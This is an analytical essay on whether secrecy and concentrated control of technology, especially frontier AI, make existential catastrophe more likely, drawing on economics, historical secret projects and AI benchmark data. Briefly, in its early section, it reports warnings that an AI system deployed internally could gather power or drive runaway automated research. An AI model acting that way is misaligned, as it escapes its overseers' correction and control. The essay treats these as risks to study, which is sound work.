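# Do secrecy and concentrated control of technology raise existential risk?

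## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Governments and companies often hide their most powerful technology. The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, and the leading artificial intelligence companies now withhold many details of how they build their systems. Some writers on global catastrophe argue that secrecy and concentrated control make a civilisation-ending disaster more likely. In their view, secrecy, technical advance and economic power strengthen one another, so the most advanced knowledge gathers in a few organisations that nobody outside can check. Their opponents think openness is the greater danger, because it speeds up races between rivals and gives more people access to dangerous knowledge.

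Pieced together from its various versions, the argument is a chain of four links:

1. Secrecy protects a technical lead. Rivals who cannot see a method have to rediscover it, and that takes time.
2. The lead brings money and power, through sales, military strength or political influence.
3. Money and power pay for more research and for more secrecy.
4. The people in charge then take large risks that nobody outside can check.

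The first three links form a loop in which more research and tighter secrecy lengthen the lead, and a longer lead brings in more money. If the loop works, the gap between insiders and everyone else widens by itself. But even without the loop, a small group with a lead of a few months could take one enormous gamble during that time. Proof that secret leads always leak away would therefore rule out an ever-widening gap, but not the danger of such a gamble. A permanent lead is also not obviously an existential problem if a court or a parliament can stop the people who hold it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who claims it leads there has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

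Recent writing on AI covers several of the links separately. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, covers the step from a lead to power. It argues that if AI systems automate AI development, one developer might pull far ahead, and a small number of people could then use a huge AI workforce to seize power over existing institutions, or grow so rich that those institutions no longer matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers the step from power back to research. It describes corporate advantages in data and computing power as self-reinforcing, and says that just five companies control the foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers the missing outside check on internal deployment, a company's use of an AI system for its own work before or without public release. It warns that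 automated research inside a company could accelerate out of control, or an AI system could gather power there, and that society might have little time to respond by the time anyone outside noticed.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* depends on secrecy more than the other accounts do. But much of the loop would run even without secrecy, because a company could publish all its methods and still own more chips than all its critics combined.

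### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge uses a definition along these lines, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking as its executive director in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, gave the example of an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. Ice on a road is a risk factor for a crash in the same sense; nobody dies of the ice. (Researchers also have a formal test for a risk factor, which compares the total risk with the condition at its worst and at its best.)

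Secrecy means deliberately withholding information about research: that it exists, how it works, what it found, what it can do, or what went wrong. Chemical companies knew in the 1970s that PFAS, a family of compounds found in many non-stick pans, were toxic, according to the show notes of the podcast The Great Simplification. Most people who cooked with those pans did not know. Openness means that outsiders have access to the same information, and it varies in kind and degree. An AI company can publish its code without disclosing its safety tests, or describe what a system can do without saying what goals it trained the system to pursue.

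Concentrated control means that a few people decide how to develop and use a powerful technology. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to outsiders who can check them and impose consequences. For example, a restaurant is accountable to a health inspector, who can enter the kitchen and shut the place down. The inspector does not need the sauce recipe, so accountability can exist without much openness. Even complete openness does not guarantee accountability, because outsiders who can read everything may still have no power to change it.

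Researchers as well as essayists worry about concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds, in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own), included "power centralization" among the AI risks that 272 experts assessed. However, its definition stresses unequal benefits and growing social inequality, which are harms well short of the end of civilisation. The study also lists competition between AI developers as a separate risk. A merger of developers would leave fewer competitors but more concentration, so reducing one of these risks may increase the other.

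### Secrecy without concentration, and the reverse

Secrecy and concentration often occur together, and it is easy to run them into one. They vary independently, as four ways of organising research make plain:

| | One body in control | Several or many independent bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A secret weapons project, such as the wartime atomic bomb project | Rival secretive companies, such as the leading AI developers |
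| Open | An open international laboratory, such as CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva | Open research by many groups, such as the work on the early internet |

A reform can change how widely control of a technology is shared without changing how secret the technology is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies should take over most of the largest AI training runs, partly through preferential sales of the most advanced chips to the partnership. By the paper's own account, this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". AI would then sit in the left-hand column of the table. Whether it stayed in the top row would depend on a separate decision by the partnership about what to publish.

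The columns are coarse because they count independent projects, and two or three executives may decide everything within a single company. Four companies are more than one project, but still very few compared with the billions of people who would live with the results. Most complaints about concentration in AI are about rival secretive companies, which also have a reason to race, meaning to accept more danger in order to finish first. A lone secret project has no such reason as long as it believes it is alone.

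### Who makes the claim

Luke Kemp, an Australian scholar of societal collapse who has worked at CSER, makes the broadest version of the claim. When CSER announced his 2021 BBC Future article, *Agents of Doom*, it summarised his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all have the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power". Florian Jehn, who has co-written work with Kemp, restates the case sympathetically in *Who shapes global risk?* (2026). He argues that only large institutions have the resources to endanger everybody, for example by building nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and the American president can order a strike alone. Very few companies build powerful new AI models. Jehn argues that such institutions often lack effective oversight, which lets them conceal risks, and that they take the profits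 while the public bears the danger. He thinks profit and competition drive them to accept the risk, and doubts that they want to ruin the world.

Kemp's chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) extends the point to all human-made catastrophic hazards. He argues that a few powerful producers are responsible for these hazards and have done much to obstruct society's response. His main example is the fossil-fuel industry, in which several giant companies suppressed their own climate research while the industry paid to cast doubt on public research.

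This evidence supports the claim about concentration much better than the claim about secrecy. Nuclear arsenals are not secret, and they could hardly deter anyone if they were. Climate science has appeared in public reports for more than three decades, and emissions have continued. The oil companies hid knowledge of a hazard, which gave them no technical lead, so the case is relevant to unchecked risk-taking but hardly to the idea that secrecy keeps an organisation ahead. Some of the evidence for concentration also involves far more than a small number of people. The chapter traces over 75% of cumulative emissions to ten national emitters, and Jehn counts the whole European Union as one of three main actors.

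Kemp also criticizes the standard definition of existential risk. Later refinements of that definition tie humanity's "potential" to technological maturity, meaning the greatest feasible control over the environment and the highest feasible economic output. Kemp objects that, by this measure, a humanity that chose to live within the planet's limits would count as a catastrophe. He prefers to speak of the overall likelihood of extinction in a given period, to which particular threats contribute, and he writes that "no single hazard is an existential risk". On this view, one should ask how much secrecy adds to that likelihood, rather than whether it is an existential risk of its own.

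*Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp's book on the collapse of states, traces the idea through history. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society that a few people dominate through their ability to inflict violence. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Henry Wismayer's profile of Kemp, he names three "fuels" for such societies: resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few can monopolise; and land that people cannot easily leave. Bronze weapons are an early example of the second fuel. The materials and skill needed to make them were scarce, so whoever controlled the supply had an advantage over every rival. This is close to a technical lead turning into power, though scarcity played the role that secrecy has in the four-link chain. Kemp regards the present world as a single "Global Goliath", and he thinks a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy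 and freedom, is plausible.

Kemp built a dataset of 300 states spanning five thousand years for the book. None of their collapses caused human extinction, and by his own account collapse was often good for ordinary people. Around the Mediterranean, for example, people began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. The data bear on why unequal, top-heavy states fail. Kemp's argument about human extinction also needs the premise that global interdependence and modern weapons would make the next collapse far worse than earlier ones. That premise may well be right, but data on past states are not evidence for it.

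Kemp's most vivid example of an unchecked risk is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Physicists on the project had warned of a non-zero possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. Kemp imagines a "Trinity jury" of 100 Americans, drawn by lottery, and told Wismayer that it would almost certainly have voted against the test. Nobody can check that, and the vote would depend heavily on what the jurors heard about how likely ignition was. The example still isolates the last step of the argument, because a few people secretly accepted a risk on behalf of everyone alive.

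A narrower argument comes from Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay of July 2026. Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. He denies that shutting it away in "a handful of secretive labs" makes it safe. "Safety is not secrecy," he writes. "Safety is error correction." Medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes, and if AI might threaten the whole species, then more of the best researchers should be working to understand the danger. (The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had argued along similar lines about military secrecy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, has done so about building advanced AI in secret.)

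In this version of the claim, control is concentrated because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Universities cannot keep up, so scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few companies. Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier". His example is a policy that let Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, secretly degrade some responses to users who appeared to be training competing systems. He objects mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. Outsiders did learn of the policy, however, and Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained, which counts slightly against his argument.

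Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and frontier-scale computing power, though he admits that it would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. His precedent is the internet, whose designers kept the basic protocols open although the telecoms and computing incumbents had strong incentives to close them. He credits that decision with the rise of cloud computing, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the cloud market has since consolidated around a few providers. The precedent therefore supports his case less than he allows, since open protocols did not prevent concentration in a market built on them.

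Richard Dolan, a writer on UFOs, takes the argument furthest. He coined the term "breakaway civilization" for a hidden elite whose science has surpassed everyone else's. According to *The Secret Space Program and Breakaway Civilization*, a Films For Action page about one of his lectures, classified breakthroughs "leap-frogged over each other" until they produced a society with substantially more advanced science and technology. *A.D. After Disclosure*, a book by Dolan and Bryce Zabel excerpted on the website Modisti, says this society has partly underground infrastructure that gives it a high degree of secrecy and independence.

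In Dolan's version, as *No Flying Saucers Required* explains, small factions control technology that they reverse-engineered from crashed alien spacecraft. No public evidence has confirmed that such craft exist or that anybody copied them, and the theory is hard to test because a believer can take the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. This version assumes that all four links in the chain hold completely and that nothing leaks. The same essay points out that the supposed faction draws its talent and materials from the civilisation it has left, and that "breakaway faction" would be a better name. Ordinary secret projects depend on the outside world in the same way, since they hire from the same universities as everybody else and their staff change jobs.

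Kemp and Konwinski, by contrast, write about real organisations, so historians can find out how long a technological lead lasted and sometimes what a laboratory hid.

### What the dispute turns on

Whether the loop starts depends on how long secret leads last. If rivals usually catch up within months or a few years, through spies, departing staff or independent discovery, the loop never starts and only the one-off gamble remains. It could start if a lead lasted for decades and provided the resources to extend itself.

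Secrecy may make research more dangerous if hidden work escapes correction, as Konwinski thinks it does. But hidden work may also be about as careful as open work, and better protected from theft.

Openness could be even more dangerous than secrecy if published methods help rivals race or give a weapon to someone who could not have invented it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. The outcome depends on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on who holds authority in practice.

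## Can a secret technical lead sustain itself?

Suppose a company finds a way to train an AI system for half of what its rivals pay, and keeps the method secret. It can undercut them, or charge the same price and keep the difference. It spends the extra money on chips and researchers, and makes its next improvement before anyone else has worked out the first. It now has more to lose from a leak, so it publishes less and guards its offices better. Any step in this loop can fail. Customers may not want the cheaper system, the new researchers may find nothing, or a rival may discover the same method within weeks.

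### Why a secret is worth money

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the hope of monopoly profit drives much technical progress, because few firms would pay to develop a new method if every competitor could use it the next day. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, explained in 1962 that any number of people can use the same idea at once, and its inventor can hardly charge them for it once it is public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws on both in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He writes that monopoly profits make products more expensive in the short run but can pay for research that leaves people better off later. A rule that pushed AI developers to give up trade secrets might therefore slow the field down. Bostrom does not consider this argument decisive, because free exchange also saves researchers from repeating one another's work.

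An inventor who wants a monopoly can patent the invention or keep it secret. A patent gives the exclusive right to use an invention, usually for 20 years from the application, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. A trade secret has no time limit and needs no publication. The law punishes people who steal a trade secret or break a promise to keep it, but it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product apart. Secrecy therefore suits processes that customers never see, such as training an AI system. A patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce, because the owner could not easily tell whether a competitor was using the method in its own data centre.

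Arrow also noticed that ideas are hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and then he no longer needs to pay. A patent holder can avoid this problem by publishing the method and charging for a licence. The holder of a trade secret mostly has to use it himself, so secrecy, besides favouring profit, concentrates the benefits in one organisation.

Another part of Arrow's work counts against the loop. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year from its present product and could earn $15 million from a better one. It gains only $5 million by innovating, because the new product replaces the old, while a newcomer would gain the full $15 million. A leader that feels safe therefore has less reason to innovate than its rivals. Its incentive returns if it expects a newcomer to succeed, because it would then lose its old profit if it didn't innovate.

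Some of the profit would survive without secrecy. Bostrom points out that copying takes time and effort, so the first firm to use an idea has a short monopoly even if it publishes everything. The firm can also profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company whose new technique opens up ore it already owns. The company still profits from that ore if other mines copy the technique. The equivalent in AI is computing power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) combines the two advantages, arguing that AI companies could absorb a large part of the world economy if advanced systems continue to require both huge capital spending and proprietary knowledge. He adds that this depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the best models.

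### What shrinks a lead

People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way ideas spread between AI laboratories. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, and Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI. A researcher who takes no documents can still remember which experiments failed, which may save the next employer months. Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Bostrom argues that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from showing their work, so a laboratory that wants them has a selfish reason to let them publish.

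Spies can shorten a lead further, as Soviet agents did with the American atomic bomb. In 2010 an American jury convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, of selling design secrets to China. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors in 2026 about similar threats from hackers working for states, people who might take a job there under a false identity, and outsiders who might pressure its employees.

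Rivals may also find the method themselves, since they read the same older papers, buy similar chips and run into the same problems. Knowing that something can work helps them a lot, because they no longer have to wonder whether to try it. Releasing a product gives them this knowledge even if the developer hides the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and kept the full reasoning hidden from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the coding benchmark WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. According to the same analysis, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

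A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its business, and its rivals can read what it discloses. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 disclosed its revenue, its contracts for computing power and its plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely and concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Competitors learn from the filing where the company is heading and roughly what it can afford, but not how to train the model, so disclosure to investors shrinks a technical lead much less than a departing researcher can.

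### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model makes the contest between growth and leakage easier to see. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real organisation, and the figures below serve only as an illustration. Let L be the lead in months, meaning the time that outsiders would need, at their present pace, to reach what the insiders have now. Reinvestment makes the lead grow at a rate r, and leakage of every kind makes it shrink at a rate k. After t years, a lead that started at L0 is

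L(t) = L0 × e^((r−k)t)

If a lead starts at six months, leakage is 0.6 a year and reinvestment adds 0.2 a year, the exponent after two years is (0.2 − 0.6) × 2 = −0.8, and the lead has fallen to 2.7 months. The table shows the effect of changing only r.

| Growth rate r (leakage k = 0.6) | Lead at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |
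| 0.6 | 6 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 13.4 months | 29.7 months |

In this formula, whether the lead grows or shrinks depends only on the difference between r and k. Unless the two rates are exactly equal, the lead either vanishes or grows without limit. Unlimited growth can begin because money speeds up progress, or because leaks decrease while the rate of progress stays the same.

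That follows only from the assumption that a bigger lead brings a proportionally bigger gain. If the leader instead gains a fixed 2.4 months on its rivals every year, however far ahead it is, while leakage still removes 0.6 of the lead a year, the lead settles at 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = 4 months. An organisation can therefore stay ahead of its rivals for many years without pulling further away from them.

Automated research might make the gain proportional to the lead after all. In an ordinary company, a technical lead has to produce sales, which then pay for skilled people, who are scarce and take months to hire. If AI systems do the research, a bigger lead directly speeds up the work that extends it, because the better system does that work. The company can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips, without selling anything first. Automation may also lower k, since fewer human researchers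 would know the methods and be able to take them elsewhere.

The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Experiments need chips no matter how many researchers want to run them, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Theft would also do more damage, because a thief who copied the finished system would get the whole AI research staff at once. CBS News reported in October 2026 that AI was not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic considers the prospect near enough to warn investors about it. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes the company as writing that using AI to accelerate its own research may advance capabilities faster than the matching safety work. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. If that is right, several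 companies will try at once, and each will raise its own r. The leader's advantage would then depend on how much earlier it started and on who has more chips.

### Three secret leads with dates

History gives some idea of how long secret technical leads have lasted. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret. This method lets two people who have never met exchange private messages, because the key for locking a message can be public while the key for opening it stays private. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973. Researchers at Stanford published the idea in 1976, about six years after Ellis's work, and a group at MIT found essentially Cocks's scheme in 1977, about four years after he did.

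Cryptographers at IBM kept a secret for longer. By 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, they had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by comparing how pairs of slightly different messages are encrypted. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ, already knew the technique and asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990.

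The secret lead that lasted longest was in stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The American company Lockheed flew a secret prototype in 1977. The US government announced in 1980 that it had the technology, but did not acknowledge the F-117, the aircraft the programme produced, until 1988.

| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders had it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
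| Practical public-key scheme (GCHQ) | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and NSA) | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Stealth aircraft (Lockheed and the US Air Force) | 1977 | 2010 (first Russian stealth fighter flies) | About 33 years |

GCHQ kept its method secret and held a lead for several years, until others rediscovered the method independently. The agency found little practical use for it at the time, and MIT patented it. GCHQ did not publicly claim priority until 1997. Its lead brought no money or noticeable power that could have helped sustain it.

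IBM's designers had strengthened the cipher against the secret attack, and the tables of numbers that did this had been public since 1975. Outsiders studied the tables for years and suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. A product can contain traces of a secret method long before outsiders know how to interpret them.

America's lead in stealth aircraft lasted more than twenty years after the secret came out, and the theory behind it was public from the start. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published work in 1962 on how radar waves scatter from edges, and a Lockheed engineer found it in a US Air Force translation. The Soviet government did not build the aircraft. America stayed ahead because it had test ranges, specialised factories and tens of billions of dollars, and because its main rival collapsed in 1991. Secrecy explains little of the 33-year lead. The lead did sustain itself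 to some extent, since the success of the first prototypes helped to win money for later aircraft. But the money came from taxpayers through Congress, so the programme lacked the independence that Richard Dolan's hidden civilisation would need.

Three famous successes show that a secret lead of several years is possible, and that a government agency can hold one for more than a decade if few people know about it and nobody outside is looking for it. But because these cases are famous successes, they are not representative of secret projects in general.

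### How soon do large secrets leak?

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on the risk that insiders give a secret away. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. His model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance p of leaking it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak is enough. If N people keep the secret for t years, the chance F of exposure is

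F = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1−p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1−p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and Grimes uses it as the expected number of leaks a year. He estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. For the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users, he put N at 30,000 and the duration at six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, he put N at 6,700 and the duration at 25 years. For the FBI's faulty forensic science, he used 500 people and six years. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The first two cases gave a p of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million.

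If 1,000 people share a secret for ten years, the chance that it is exposed depends heavily on p, the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. The chance of exposure is 4% with Grimes's lowest estimate of p, 4.09 in a million, and 89% with the FBI estimate.

Grimes himself raises a deeper objection, which is that he fitted the model only to secrets that came out. If many others never do, the true p is lower than any of his estimates. He replies that his other choices lower his estimates. For example, he counted the whole staff of the NSA, although far fewer people can have known about the programme, and a larger N gives a smaller p. This is a fair reply, but nobody can say whether the two errors cancel, because nobody can count the secrets that are still kept.

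The formula is also technically flawed because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. Even a secret that a million people share has only an even chance of coming out in the first eight months. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), a similar analysis, found that a conspiracy involving health bodies, researchers and drug companies would have an even chance of exposure within ten weeks, which is sooner than the 2016 formula allows.

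Technical leads also differ from scandals. An employee who learns that his agency is letting patients die has a moral reason to talk, and one sentence to a journalist may end the secret. Someone who knows how to train a model cheaply has no such reason, though a rival may offer him a great deal of money. He would also seldom be able to give the secret away in one sentence, since a competitor needs the working details. Grimes thinks that secrets last probably far more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. A company could therefore lengthen its lead by telling fewer of its staff, and automated research would make that easier.

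### What the AI figures support

AI companies are a good test of the loop because they have secrets, large revenues and a need for enormous amounts of equipment. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, and in the second quarter it was nearly fifteen times what it had been a year earlier. But the company wrote in the filing, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Mowshowitz notes that growth had already slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

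Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 25 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate.

The company cannot be paying for this out of profit. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, though most of that was an accounting charge, because bonds that convert into its shares had risen in value. Mowshowitz calculates that it actually took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. Investors had given it $141 billion. So the step from power to research does work in AI, and on a vast scale, but it depends on what investors expect the company to earn one day. This matters for the loop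 because investors can back several competitors at once. Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in the same period. A follower that persuades investors can buy the same chips as the leader, which would not be possible if every company had to pay for research out of past profits.

OpenAI had the longest early lead in AI, but it did not pull away from its rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic, a much younger company, overtook it with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 different models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations of these results, that GPT-4 was an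 outlier that took rivals a long time to match and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both could be true, and neither supports the idea that a lead extends itself.

The count of 17 changes makes the contest look more open than it was because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini ranked first in September 2024 and was replaced 96 days later by OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98 days. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row, but the chart shows two shorter leads. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In the June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, effectively a tie.

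A lead over other big companies is one thing and a lead over everybody else another. For the second, the best figures concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 they were four months behind the best closed models on average. The figure had been three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has grown slightly. Estimates for particular fields and groups differ:

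| Who trails | Behind whom | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, all abilities | Best closed models | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber abilities | Best closed models | 6–7 months (October 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber abilities | Best closed models | 4–7 months (2026), down from 6–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Chinese models | Best US models | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

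The UK institute's figures come from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. They suggest the gap is shrinking, while Epoch AI's general index suggests it is growing, so it would be rash to claim a trend. All the estimates put the gap on the order of months.

The four-month lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader unless a statistical test shows that the older model is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also mentions evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

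These figures weaken the first link of the argument, since secrecy seems to protect a lead in AI for months rather than years. They support the second and third links, but not quite in the form the argument needs, because Anthropic went from almost nothing to billions in revenue without a long period of dominance. A company can therefore earn a great deal without being far ahead. The step from more research back to a longer lead has the least support, because several companies have the money at once and keep overtaking one another. The pattern is closer to the steady lead of the second illustration than to the runaway lead of the first.

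The loop may still be running for the leading companies as a group. A lag in months measures only how soon others can download a model as good as the leaders' best, which is far from being able to train the next one. Konwinski's complaint about a "permissioned frontier" would therefore still apply even if the lag fell to zero.

A lead of a few months can also matter a good deal in itself. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to repair their systems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations then disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag of open models as preparation time, in which defenders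 with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. This short private lead did some good, but it would have served an attacker equally well, and Anthropic chose the partners.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for reasons of safety, business or competition. If a company kept its best system for its own research, its public score would stay the same while its real lead grew, and it would seem to be falling behind. Rivals may also be holding models back, so the real gap could be wider or narrower than the visible one. The index also measures the gap by how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that the followers have today. This lag cannot grow by more than a month each month, even if the leader speeds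 up tenfold, so the index would show a runaway lead late, if at all.

Customers do not pay for a model they cannot use, so money limits how long a company can keep its best model secret. But Anthropic's investors have given it more than eight times its revenue for the first half of 2026, and it still has most of that money. A company with such reserves could afford to withhold its best model for some time.

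## Does secrecy make dangerous mistakes harder to correct?

If a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders who might find flaws in it can't examine it. In *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secret projects do badly in the long run for this reason. Kantrowitz had first-hand experience of military research. His laboratory experiments in the 1950s solved the problem of how to stop a missile's warhead from burning up as it reenters the atmosphere, according to *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile of him in Reason.

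Kantrowitz took his title from Niels Bohr, who had wanted governments to discuss the atomic bomb openly. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information people need for public decisions. He did not object to hiding a submarine's position, and he accepted that a country which publishes more also tells its enemies more. But he claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry, the open side gains more than it gives away.

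### Errors that powerful people protect

The philosopher Karl Popper described scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error, and Kantrowitz thought secrecy damaged both. A trial can begin only if somebody listens to an unexpected idea, which people inside a hierarchy seldom do. Inventors usually overcome this by first winning support outside the organisation. That is much harder in a secret project, because they are not allowed to tell outsiders what they are working on.

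Kantrowitz explained how errors survive by separating "ordinary" errors from "cherished" ones. People can correct an ordinary error, such as a slip in a calculation, without embarrassing anyone powerful. A cherished error is one that powerful people have reasons of prestige, politics or money to keep. Suppose a general has assured Congress that a radar can tell real warheads from decoys, and an engineer's test shows that it cannot. In open science, the engineer could publish the result, and the general's experts would have to answer it in journals or at conferences. In a secret project, both sides argue in front of the same few superiors, and the side with more political strength tends to win, even if the arguments are put in technical terms.

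Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for large advances. Planners can map out a small improvement, but a large one involves research, whose speed depends on how quickly people find their mistakes.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order that forbade officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz thought the list showed what secrecy can be used for. He doubted that anyone could enforce the order for long, because staff see colleagues get ahead by hiding failures and copy them. As the habit becomes normal, enforcement gets harder.

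Secrecy can work in an emergency because the habit of abusing it takes time to spread. The scientific organisations America set up at the start of the Second World War recruited people who might not tolerate such abuses. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy. Nobody can test that claim, and it lets him explain away the atomic bomb project, the most famous counterexample to his theory.

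### Codes and missile defence

Kantrowitz took one piece of evidence from an opponent, Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA who objected to open research in cryptography. Inman feared that published mathematics would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or lead to codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz noticed that the first fear implied a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets might discover things that the best secret efforts of foreign governments would miss. If so, they might also discover things that the NSA had missed.

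This follows only if secrecy was the reason the foreign agencies would fail. They might have had fewer good mathematicians, in which case the NSA could have been ahead of them and of the public too, as it was with differential cryptanalysis. Inman's second fear is even weaker evidence, because the NSA would want to keep strong codes out of other hands even if it had invented them all itself.

The history of broken codes supports Kantrowitz's argument better. He told *Reason* that in both world wars the Germans kept using codes that the British had already broken. Researchers who work openly can attack a code and warn its users that an enemy might be able to break it too. But the British codebreakers also worked in secret, and that didn't stop them from finding the Germans' mistakes.

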